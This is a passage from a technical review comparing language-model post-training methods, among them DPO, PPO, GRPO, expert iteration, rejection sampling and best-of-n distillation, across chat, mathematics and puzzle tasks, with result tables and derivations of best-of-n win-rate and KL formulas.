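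The base model also made a large difference. After DPO on pairs that included their own answers, Llama 7B, of the same family and size as AlpacaFarm's model, won 45.0% of comparisons and Mistral 7B won 71.1%. With the pairs swapped, Llama won 47.6% and Mistral 68.5%. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by less than three points, while the two models remained more than 20 points apart.

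One weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4 was both teacher and judge. It may give higher scores to text that resembles its own, which would favour a model trained to imitate it. The result also requires a teacher stronger than the model being trained, and the developer of the strongest model has none. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the conclusion to human feedback. People judge answers more easily than they write them, so human preferences can contain information that human examples lack.

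The objection applies more to the size of the gains in AlpacaFarm than to the ranking of the methods. SFT on answers from a better model than Davinci003 might have closed much of the gap between SFT and PPO. But the objection would not explain why PPO beat expert iteration and FeedME, since all three started from the same SFT model.

### Old answers and fresh ones

A stronger test starts from a model that already follows instructions well, without training it on a teacher model's answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. The model generated several answers to each request, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them. DPO used the best and worst answers, while GRPO used all of them.

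The reward model was the same throughout, so the DPO runs differed mainly in how closely the training answers matched what the policy currently produced. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began. In online DPO, the current model wrote new answers at every step. In semi-online versions, the model writing the answers was updated every 5 or 10 steps.

The table lists length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which are adjusted for judges' preference for long answers, and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests. GPT-4 Turbo (version 1106) and GPT-4o judged both benchmarks.

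| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
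| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The original table appears to have two column headings swapped. The order here follows the format of its error margins and a second table that repeats the GPT-4o results.)

Offline DPO achieved between 24% and 46% of online DPO's gain, depending on the benchmark and judge, even though both use the same loss function. This gap is far larger than the one between PPO and DPO in 2024. The advantage that earlier studies credited to PPO may therefore have come largely from its fresh samples.

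Neither online DPO nor GRPO consistently scored higher. DPO led by 3.7 to 7.9 points in three columns, and GRPO led by 3.9 points in the fourth. This version of GRPO is close to RLOO because Lanchantin and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation and made only one update per batch.

The model that generates the answers does not have to be updated at every step. Updating it every 10 steps worked about as well on three of the four measures, but scored 7.4 points lower on the fourth, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. An interval of 100 steps made training unstable on chat but worked on mathematics, where it gave 58.9% accuracy on the MATH500 test, compared with 58.7% for online DPO, 58.1% for GRPO and 53.7% for offline DPO. Longer intervals let many machines generate answers in parallel without waiting for the latest weights.

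In AlpacaFarm's simulation, by contrast, DPO on fixed pairs tied with PPO. Training length is one likely reason. AlpacaFarm's PPO peaked within 80 steps, before the policy had moved far from the SFT model, so the SFT model's answers were still fairly representative of the policy's own. Lanchantin and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps and chose the best checkpoint. A reward model that stays reliable for longer lets the policy move further from the SFT model, which makes the original answers less relevant.

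These results also weaken the weak-baseline objection, because the starting model had already been through its developer's instruction training. It learned only from its own answers and those of earlier versions, so imitating a stronger teacher can't explain the gain. But the experiment did not include SFT on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't show whether that would have worked as well.

### What chat training did to mathematics

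Training on chat alone made the same model much worse at mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues tried several combinations of chat requests, scored by the reward model, and mathematics problems, scored by a program that checks the final answer. They used online DPO for all the training and GPT-4o as the judge for both chat benchmarks.

| Model and training | MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
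|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 67.2 | 43.5 | 56.4 |

After chat training, the 8B model beat the 70B model by 19 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 32 on mathematics. The chat score doesn't measure general ability. The model with the highest AlpacaEval score in the table has the lowest mathematics score.

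Mixing the two kinds of reward avoided most of the damage and kept the gains on chat. The order of training also mattered, since training on chat after mathematics erased everything the model had learned about mathematics in the first stage. Comparing algorithms only by win rate would miss these losses, and nearly all of AlpacaFarm's results are win rates.

### Selecting answers that meet explicit constraints

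Some instructions contain requirements that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words" or "no commas". Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind RAFT, used these to test selection methods in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They wrote nine close variants of each of the 541 requests in IFEval by rephrasing the request, adding a harmless extra requirement or changing a detail such as the word count. A model passes a group only if it satisfies the original request and all nine variants.

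This standard is much harder to meet. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, satisfied 95.9% of the original requests but passed only 78.4% of the groups. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the figures were 73.0% and 34.8%.

Dong and colleagues then fine-tuned the Qwen model on two datasets with the ordinary SFT loss. Training on Alpaca's general examples made it slightly less reliable. For the second dataset, they used rejection sampling to collect answers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to further variants of the IFEval requests. Training on these answers raised the Qwen model's group score above 45% after 200 steps. Imitating selected answers can therefore produce a sizeable gain in instruction following, at least under favourable conditions. Here, the teacher was a much stronger model, and the training prompts were variants of the same requests as the test prompts, with only exact duplicates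 removed.

This resembles expert iteration, but in expert iteration the model learns from its own best answers. None of the studies in this section trained a model that way on general instructions, so they neither confirm nor refute AlpacaFarm's small gain from a single round. DPO's benefit from fresh answers suggests that several rounds might do better, because each round would sample from an improved model.

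Best-of-n sampling has stronger support. Dong and colleagues drew several answers to each request and counted the request as satisfied if any of them passed the check. With one answer per request, Qwen3 4B passed 52.5% of the groups, Qwen3 8B passed 58.8% and Llama 3.3 70B passed 71.0%. With three answers per request, both Qwen3 models overtook Llama's one-answer score. The gains levelled off at about 12 answers.

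A calculation shows why a few extra answers help so much here. If a model satisfied each request with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in a group 35% of the time. With three independent attempts at each request, it would succeed at least once with probability 0.999, and it would pass 99% of the groups. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same requests.

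The experiment assumes a checker that makes no mistakes. This is nearly true of a program that checks word counts and commas, but not of a reward model used to choose between speeches.

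## Experiments on other tasks, where simple methods often did well

Expert iteration brought little improvement in AlpacaFarm, and most later comparisons on chat left it out. Researchers kept testing it against PPO and GRPO on mathematics, summaries and puzzles, where it often did as well or better. But the results on these tasks conflict, so a method's performance on one task poorly predicts its performance on another, and is even less informative about open-ended instructions.

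### School mathematics

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration, PPO and a form of reward conditioning on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with 1,319 test questions. Its Llama 2 models are long out of date, but its methods are similar to AlpacaFarm's.

For expert iteration, they drew 96 solutions to each training question, threw out the wrong ones and the duplicates, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the rest. Accuracy stopped rising after two rounds. PPO started from the SFT model and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Three other versions of PPO used a learned reward model, rewarded intermediate steps, or did both.

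| Method | 7B accuracy (%) | 13B accuracy (%) | 7B, solved at least once in 96 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41 | 48 | 72 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 80 |
| PPO, four versions | 43–46 | 50–51 | 71–79 |
| Reward conditioning | 45 | 51 | 73 |

With 1,319 questions, the difference between two of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Expert iteration's 7-point gain over SFT is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its 2-point lead over the best version of PPO could be, so it is safer to conclude only that it at least matched PPO. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, expert iteration achieved half of PPO's gain with simulated labels and about an eighth with human labels.

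Havrilla and colleagues also started PPO and expert iteration from the pretrained model, without SFT. The size of the gap between the two methods depended heavily on the test, even within school mathematics. On GSM8K, PPO scored one point higher at both model sizes. On SVAMP, a second set of word problems, expert iteration reached 58% with the 7B model and 69% with the 13B model, while PPO reached 44% and 51%.

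Reward conditioning did poorly even though it trained on solutions from the best expert-iteration model. Each step carried a "good" or "bad" label, and the trained model was less accurate than the one that had written the solutions. After a "bad" label it often wrote a valid step and went on to the right answer, so it had not learned what the labels meant. An even mix of good and bad steps gave the worst results, and adding more good steps helped. This fits AlpacaFarm, where reward conditioning also failed to benefit from bad answers.

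Havrilla and colleagues offer three reasons why expert iteration kept up with PPO:

1. Text generation is deterministic, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. PPO's advantage over copying good examples shows mainly where the same action can have different outcomes.
2. Neither method explored much. An SFT model with half the usual training already solved 76% of the problems at least once in 96 tries, close to the 80% for expert iteration. Both methods mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.
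3. The reward was trustworthy, so expert iteration did not need PPO's protections against over-optimisation, clipping and the KL penalty.

The first reason can't explain why the ranking changed on instructions, because answering a chat request is just as deterministic. The second probably applies to chat as well, at least over AlpacaFarm's short training runs. That leaves the third, which Havrilla and colleagues use to explain PPO's lead in AlpacaFarm. But best-of-16 sampling gained more there than expert iteration did with the same reward model, so expert iteration's weakness seems to come from how it learns from the chosen answers rather than how it chooses them.

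Expert iteration needed roughly ten times as many sampled solutions as PPO, which peaked after about 60,000, but both took about a day because PPO's memory use slowed it down. When Havrilla and colleagues cut expert iteration from 96 samples per question to 4 in the runs without SFT, it needed about as many samples as PPO and scored only a few points lower.

### Seventeen algorithms on summaries and dialogue

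In the Google benchmark *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in over 3,500 training runs. They gave each algorithm the same tuning budget, a grid of three settings with three values each. One task was summarising Reddit posts, and the other was dialogue from HH-RLHF, the set of human comparisons that Xu and colleagues also used. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already fine-tuned for the task.

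The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred each method's answer to the SFT model's. Best-of-n cloning is expert iteration with 2, 4 or 8 samples per prompt. DPO sampled new answers during training. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss.

| Method | Summaries, win rate over SFT (%) | Dialogue, win rate over SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
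| DPO with fresh answers | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

On summaries, cloning did about as well as DPO and IPO. On dialogue, cloning fell 11 points behind DPO, and IPO did no better than SFT. Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so cloning's drop from 68% on summaries to 58% on dialogue is about twice the standard error of the difference. With a smaller judge of 2 billion parameters, cloning's win rates were 64% on summaries and 52% on dialogue. The dialogue prompts are closer to AlpacaFarm's instructions, and cloning's weaker result on them agrees with AlpacaFarm's.

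PPO trailed cloning by ten points on summaries and led it by only one on dialogue, whereas in AlpacaFarm it beat expert iteration in both versions. Tuning may partly explain the difference. The tuning grid for PPO covered the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not the value model's starting point or the batch size, which other researchers had found important. Giving each method the same number of tuning runs favours those with few settings, while AlpacaFarm's tuning favoured PPO.

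The judge is another weakness, since Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always gave the better answer would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO won 75%, about 1.5 standard errors more, so either chance raised its score or some of the judge's mistakes consistently favoured it. The policy was also small, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

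### Learning only from correct answers: two conflicting results

Recent work on tasks with checkable answers mostly uses GRPO, so the practical question is now whether training a model only on its own correct answers works as well.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that it nearly can. In each iteration, they took 1,024 mathematics problems from a pool of about 860,000 and sampled four solutions to each from the current model. RAFT trained only on the correct solutions. Their variant, RAFT++, added PPO's probability ratio and clipping. They tuned every algorithm and tested on three mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 sampled attempts at each problem.

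| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, average accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the first model and 84% on the second, while RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to a rapid loss of variety in the model's output, which left fewer new solutions to learn from. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, the Llama model kept more variety and did better late in training.

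They also asked why GRPO beat plain REINFORCE, which used rewards of 1 and −1 with no baseline. The largest improvement came from dropping problems on which all four solutions were wrong, which GRPO ignores automatically. Subtracting each problem's average score from REINFORCE's rewards should make it ignore these problems too, but doing so did not raise the reward, so ignoring them does not fully explain GRPO's advantage.

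*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) reports a less favourable result for simple methods on a counting puzzle. In a typical problem, the model starts with a range of integers, keeps the multiples of 7, multiplies them by 3, applies a few more steps and answers with a single number. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, another name for expert iteration, using the same training problems and checker for both, and registered the main predictions before training.

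Chaudhry trained Qwen3 4B Base with rejection sampling and with GRPO, using LoRA for both. For rejection sampling, Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each problem from the base model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Chaudhry did 27 tuning runs for rejection sampling and none for GRPO. The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and the 73 of those mixed problems that the base model solved sometimes but not always.

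| Training | Easy problems (%) | Mixed problems (%) | Sometimes-solved problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, one round | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | – | – | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

The base model scored 67.3% on the same 300 test problems, so one round of rejection sampling hardly changed accuracy, while GRPO added 7 to 11.5 points. GRPO's answers were longer and more often cut off at the length limit, which counted as a failure. GRPO would still lead by 6 to 8 points if all of its cut-off answers were wrong and all of those from rejection sampling were right.

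Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems. The base model solved 29% of them, the rejection-sampling models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed training set but accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers, so rejection sampling mostly trained the model on what it could already do. Given 64 tries, though, the base model was able to solve 98% of the first 100 test problems, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

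Training on the 73 sometimes-solved problems closed none of the gap. Chaudhry had predicted that it would close most of it, because GRPO learns only from problems with mixed results. Three rounds, each with new answers from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. This share is approximate, because scoring the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

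### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | Mathematics (2025) | Counting task (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | About 860,000 | 73 to 100 |
| Source of the correct answers | Current model, at every iteration | Base model once, or the latest model in three rounds |
| Answers per problem | 4 per iteration | 192 in all, or 64 per round |
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B Base with LoRA |
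| Score | Average of 16 sampled attempts | One attempt, taking the likeliest token each time |

The most obvious possible explanation is how often each method sampled fresh answers from the current model. RAFT did so throughout training. In the counting task, rejection sampling did so once or three times, while GRPO did so 300 times. The improvement from using three rounds is consistent with this explanation. As a model gets better at hard problems, it produces more correct answers to them, which training on a fixed set of answers would miss.

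The small number of problems probably made this worse. With 100 or fewer, rejection sampling went through the same solutions several times. Chaudhry did not test whether a larger pool would have helped.

The choice of score matters too. When Chaudhry averaged over eight sampled attempts, rejection sampling improved on the base model by 9 to 12 points, compared with almost no improvement on the single-attempt score, and GRPO improved by 28 to 35. But a reward for stating an explicit final answer, right or wrong, also raised the sampled score by 18 points, and it lowered the single-attempt score. Much of an improvement in sampled accuracy can therefore come from stating answers more explicitly. Xiong and colleagues used sampled accuracy. If part of the gain in their experiment came from more explicit answers, all their methods would share it, and RAFT would look closer to GRPO than it was in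 problem-solving.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with two versions of fine-tuning, all using fresh answers from the current model throughout training. One version fine-tuned only on correct answers, and the other also lowered the probability of wrong ones. In Countdown, one of their two tasks, the model must combine three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

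| Model and task | Correct answers only (%) | Correct and wrong answers (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 51.7 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 44.0 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown | 56.9 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

On GSM8K, training on correct answers alone scored 3 to 4 points below GRPO in each comparison. On Countdown, it scored 18 points lower with one Qwen model, 6 points higher with a smaller one, and about the same with Llama. The test had about 1,000 problems, too many for the random choice of problems to explain the 18-point and 6-point gaps, though differences between training runs might explain part of them. Using fresh answers is evidently not enough to guarantee that the simple method matches GRPO.

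Results also depend on the quality of the model that writes the answers. *Beyond English-Centric Training*, a 2025 study of reasoning in several languages, reports an average accuracy of 46.3% after SFT on ready-made solutions, 66.8% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 71.5% after GRPO. But the samples for rejection-sampling fine-tuning came from the model that GRPO had already trained. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn much of GRPO's improvement by copying, but not that rejection sampling could have produced that improvement by itself.

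### Rankings that reversed with model size

The best method can also change with the size of the model. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K with the same code and data. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers. One preference method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

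| Method | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | Not run |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO went from last to first, and SFT fell from second to last. At least part of the reason is that these scores count an answer only if the number appears in the required format. Li also scored the answers with a more flexible rule, which lowered SimPO's result at 7B by 4.9 points and raised SFT's by 3.9. That shrinks SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6, well within the noise. At this size, SimPO seems to have been better mainly at putting its answers in the required format.

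Undertraining may also have hurt SFT's performance. All the methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and, at 7B, LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate. Chaudhry also used LoRA and, after tuning, chose rates 10 and 50 times as high for two of the training sets. Li found no effect of LoRA at 3B, but could not run full fine-tuning at 7B.

Training on one kind of problem produced a ranking of methods that held only for that kind of problem. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.47 points on three benchmarks of general reasoning. Li also tested 20 versions of DPO at this size, and none was significantly better than the original.

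Li's study did not test expert iteration, since its SFT did not use selected samples, and it does not establish how GRPO would rank at 7B. It shows that a ranking from a small model may not hold on a larger one. This caution applies to both the 2-billion-parameter Google benchmark and AlpacaFarm.

### What separates these tasks from open instructions

The tasks on which simple methods did well tend to have three features that open instructions lack.

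These tasks have exact checkers, so a program can pick out correct answers however rare they are. If a model solves a problem only 3% of the time, 96 attempts will contain at least one correct solution about 95% of the time, and the checker will find it. A reward model can't guarantee that. Filtering by results also helps on longer tasks. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) trained software-engineering agents on recorded attempts to fix bugs. Leaving out the attempts that failed their tests raised the share of problems solved by 2.4 percentage points. Keeping those attempts but not training on their faulty steps raised it by 3.7 points, so discarding every failed attempt lost some useful training data, even with an exact check.

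Math word problems have one right answer, so a model that reproduces any correct solution gets full marks, whatever the wording. With open instructions, the best of 16 answers may be only slightly better than the second best, and a model that copies it imperfectly can easily lose that small advantage.

The prompts in these tasks are narrow. Training and test problems look alike, so a habit learned on one problem, such as stating the answer in the expected place, helps with nearly all the others. Before training, Li's 3B model scored 10.7% on GSM8K under the strict scoring rule and 62.9% under the flexible one, so any method could gain a lot from format alone. AlpacaFarm's test instructions range from poems to programs, and no single habit of this kind improves the responses to all of them, except perhaps writing longer responses, which judges tend to reward.

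### Results that do not fit

The counting task has all three features, yet one round of rejection sampling barely improved on the base model. Countdown also has an exact checker and narrow prompts, and whether learning from correct answers or GRPO did better there depended on the model. *HexIt*, a 2026 paper on dividing solid shapes into blocks, found that copying successful attempts improved a model, while PPO and GRPO updates made it worse.

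Best-of-n cloning did well on summarization in the Google benchmark, beating PPO by ten points, even though summaries have no exact checker and no single right answer. Narrow prompts may be enough for cloning to work well, or PPO may have needed better tuning.

Results also depend partly on how often the model already succeeds. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) applied expert iteration to agents that run experiments in simulated worlds, and the share of tasks completed rose only from 9.0% to 14.8%. The agents improved in all ten kinds of world where the starting model sometimes succeeded, but gained at most one success in each of the five where it never did. Later rounds may run into a similar limit. In *OptProver* (2026), a study of formal proofs, the first round of expert iteration brought the largest gain and each later round brought less.

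A learned reward sometimes does as well as an exact checker. *G3PO* (2026) compares GRPO, trained with a mathematics checker, with a related algorithm trained with a reward model that scores reasoning steps. GRPO did slightly better on the easier tests, but the two were close on the harder ones, where the related algorithm sometimes led. The algorithms differed as well as the rewards, so this is only a rough test of the checker's value.

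The choice of algorithm still matters when a program can check the answers. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) studies requests whose constraints can be verified this way. GRPO consistently beat DPO when both used the same prompts, checkers and starting models, even though the preferred answer in each of DPO's pairs met all the constraints and the rejected one broke at least one.

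Online DPO's advantage over offline DPO did hold for both checkable and open tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on fresh answers from the current model helped on mathematics as it did on chat. Across three mathematics tests, offline DPO achieved 44% to 56% of online DPO's gain, generally a larger share than on chat.

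## Theory and ablations: why imitating the best answers can gain so little

In AlpacaFarm, the four methods that train a model to imitate selected or labelled answers took the bottom four places. On mathematics, however, imitation has sometimes come close to reinforcement learning. The weak results on instructions have several possible explanations. Choosing among a few answers may be too weak a form of selection, and fine-tuning may lose much of what the selection gained. Imitation also can't directly make bad answers less likely, often uses outdated samples, and may suffer more from errors in the scores. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the evidence for each has to be weighed separately.

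### How strong a selection is the best of n?

Suppose a model draws n answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and then draws one more. If no two answers tie, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best of them all. The last answer has one chance in n + 1, so the kept answer beats it with probability

n / (n + 1)

The KL divergence takes one more step. Let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the model's own answers that score lower. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n sampling therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n sampling returns. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, so

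KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Chance of beating a fresh sample | KL divergence from the original policy | Largest increase in any answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 2 times |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 4 times |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 16 times |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 | 1,024 times |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL and win-rate formulas are only upper limits, because real models can give the same answer twice. Many papers had treated the KL formula as exact. If a model has just two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, its divergence never exceeds 0.69 however large n is. Its win rate never exceeds 75%, because half of the samples it is compared with are also the good answer, and those comparisons are ties. The formulas are nearly exact for long open-ended answers, which a model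 hardly ever repeats word for word, but inaccurate for questions with short factual answers, such as the capital of France.

The win rates in the table also apply only if the reward model that selected the answers judges them, and people may disagree with it. In AlpacaFarm, the human win rates against Davinci003 imply, by the Bradley-Terry formula, that crowdworkers would prefer a best-of-n answer to an SFT answer about 56% of the time. The theoretical figure for n = 16 is 94%. Inconsistent judges account for part of the difference, since judges who err one time in four would report a true 94% as 72%. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from the reward model's mistakes.

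Binary FeedME applies much weaker selection because it trains on the better of only two answers. With perfect labels, the chosen answer has a 67% chance of beating a fresh sample. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, that chance falls to 58% (0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3), and the KL divergence falls from 0.19 to 0.04. This error rate is realistic for crowdworkers, since judges who independently erred a quarter of the time would agree with the majority of three others 67% of the time, close to the 66% that Dubois and colleagues measured.

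Even a model that copied these choices perfectly would therefore be hard to distinguish from the SFT model. Crowdworkers with the same error rate would prefer its answers about 54% of the time, which corresponds to a gain of roughly 4 points against Davinci003. AlpacaFarm could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 5 points.

Weak selection can explain why FeedME showed no gain, but not why it fell 6.4 points below SFT with human judges, because even noisy choices are better than random ones. Any explanation of the fall is conjecture. The SFT model's score may have been high by chance. Fine-tuning may also have reinforced flaws in the training answers, which the group sampled at temperature 1.0. Unlikely tokens appear more often at that temperature than at the 0.7 used for most of the models' test answers. However, the simulated version drew its training answers from the same pool,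 and FeedME's score did not drop there, which counts against this second explanation.

### Best-of-n sampling is a good target

Expert iteration in AlpacaFarm used the best of 16 answers, a much stronger selection, and still gained little. Theory suggests that the small gain is not due to the best-of-n distribution being a worse target for imitation than the policy PPO aims at.

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-n sampling with the policy that earns the highest average reward within a fixed KL distance Δ of the original model. They set n to about e^Δ so that both would move about equally far from the original. As answers get longer, the two approaches earn nearly the same reward and their distributions become close. The proof assumes that the model chooses each token independently and that an answer's reward is a sum over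 its tokens. No real language model works like that, so the result shows only that best-of-n sampling has no built-in disadvantage in a simple case. Beirami and colleagues also found, without those assumptions, that for a model with three possible answers the best-of-n win rate at each KL distance was almost the highest attainable.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) makes the connection exact in another way. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's rank, best-of-n sampling gives the optimal policy under the usual KL-penalised objective with β = 1/(n − 1), so β is 1 for n = 2 and 0.067 for n = 16. Expert iteration and PPO therefore have similar objectives, and n controls how far the policy may move, as β does.

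However, PPO can move further from the initial model with less compute. To match a policy at a KL distance of 5, best-of-n sampling would need about 400 answers per prompt. This advantage matters only while the reward model remains accurate, and in AlpacaFarm the best n was about 16.

The selection rule also affects how much a method gains for a given KL distance. Beirami and colleagues analysed a rule that redraws until an answer scores above a threshold. If half of all answers pass, the accepted answer beats a fresh sample 75% of the time, at a KL distance of 0.69. The best of three answers has the same win rate at a distance of 0.43. Thresholds like those in ReST therefore change the model more for the same gain, although in this example they need two draws on average instead of three.

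### What fine-tuning loses

In AlpacaFarm, expert iteration kept only part of the gain from best-of-n sampling. Both methods select answers with the same reward model, so most of the shortfall must come from training the model to imitate the selected answers.

Copying is hard because selection changes the training text only slightly. The KL divergence measures this change as the extra loss that the unchanged SFT model has on the selected answers, compared with a model that imitates them perfectly. For the best of 16, this is at most 1.84 per answer, or about 0.018 per token in an answer of 100 tokens, whereas losses of 1 or 2 per token are common in fine-tuning. For FeedME with a quarter of the labels wrong, the difference is about 0.0004 per token. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand answers can easily lower its training loss by more than that by memorising particular wordings, without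 learning what made those answers better. Nobody has measured how much this contributed to the results in AlpacaFarm. Repeating expert iteration with ten times as many prompts would test this.

Imitation and reinforcement learning also differ in a way that more data would not remove. If a model can't match the best-of-n distribution exactly, the training loss determines which approximation it learns. Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), which averages over answers from the best-of-n distribution, whereas the backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own answers. The table gives an example with two good answers, A and B, and a bad one, C.

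| Policy | A | B | C | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The spread-out policy has the lower forward divergence but gives the bad answer a third of the time. The concentrated policy, which has the lower backward divergence, underuses one good answer but gives the bad answer only 1% of the time. A judge who sees one answer per prompt would prefer the concentrated policy.

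### Matching the best-of-n distribution directly

Google DeepMind tried to keep more of the gain with BOND (best-of-n distillation). Sessa and colleagues first derived the probability that best-of-n sampling gives each answer. It depends on the answer's rank, which they estimated by drawing other answers from the SFT model and counting how many scored no higher. They could then train a policy to minimize the forward divergence, the backward divergence or a weighted mixture of the two. The forward term is ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n answers, and the backward term is a policy gradient with the logarithm of the rank as its reward.

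They compared the options on summarising news articles with n = 8, estimating each rank from 16 sampled answers. Forward KL alone, the equivalent of expert iteration, produced lower-ranked answers than the other options. An equal mixture of forward and backward KL did about as well on rank as backward KL alone and came close to the target by both divergences. BOND samples its training answers during training, so a small, fixed dataset does not explain forward KL's weaker result.

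BOND can also approach the effect of a large n by repeating selection with a small one. Picking the better of two answers, each already the better of two, gives the best of four. Ten such rounds would equal best-of-1,024 if each round copied its target perfectly. When Sessa and colleagues updated the target every 1,000 steps, reward kept rising, whereas with a fixed target it levelled off, and sooner for a smaller n. AlpacaFarm ran only one round of expert iteration, so it could not accumulate gains this way.

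The practical version, J-BOND, uses just three samples per prompt:

1. Draw one answer from the current policy and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of recent policies.
2. Fine-tune the policy on the better of the two anchor answers.
3. Give the policy's own answer a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise, and make a policy-gradient update.
4. Move the anchor slightly towards the policy.

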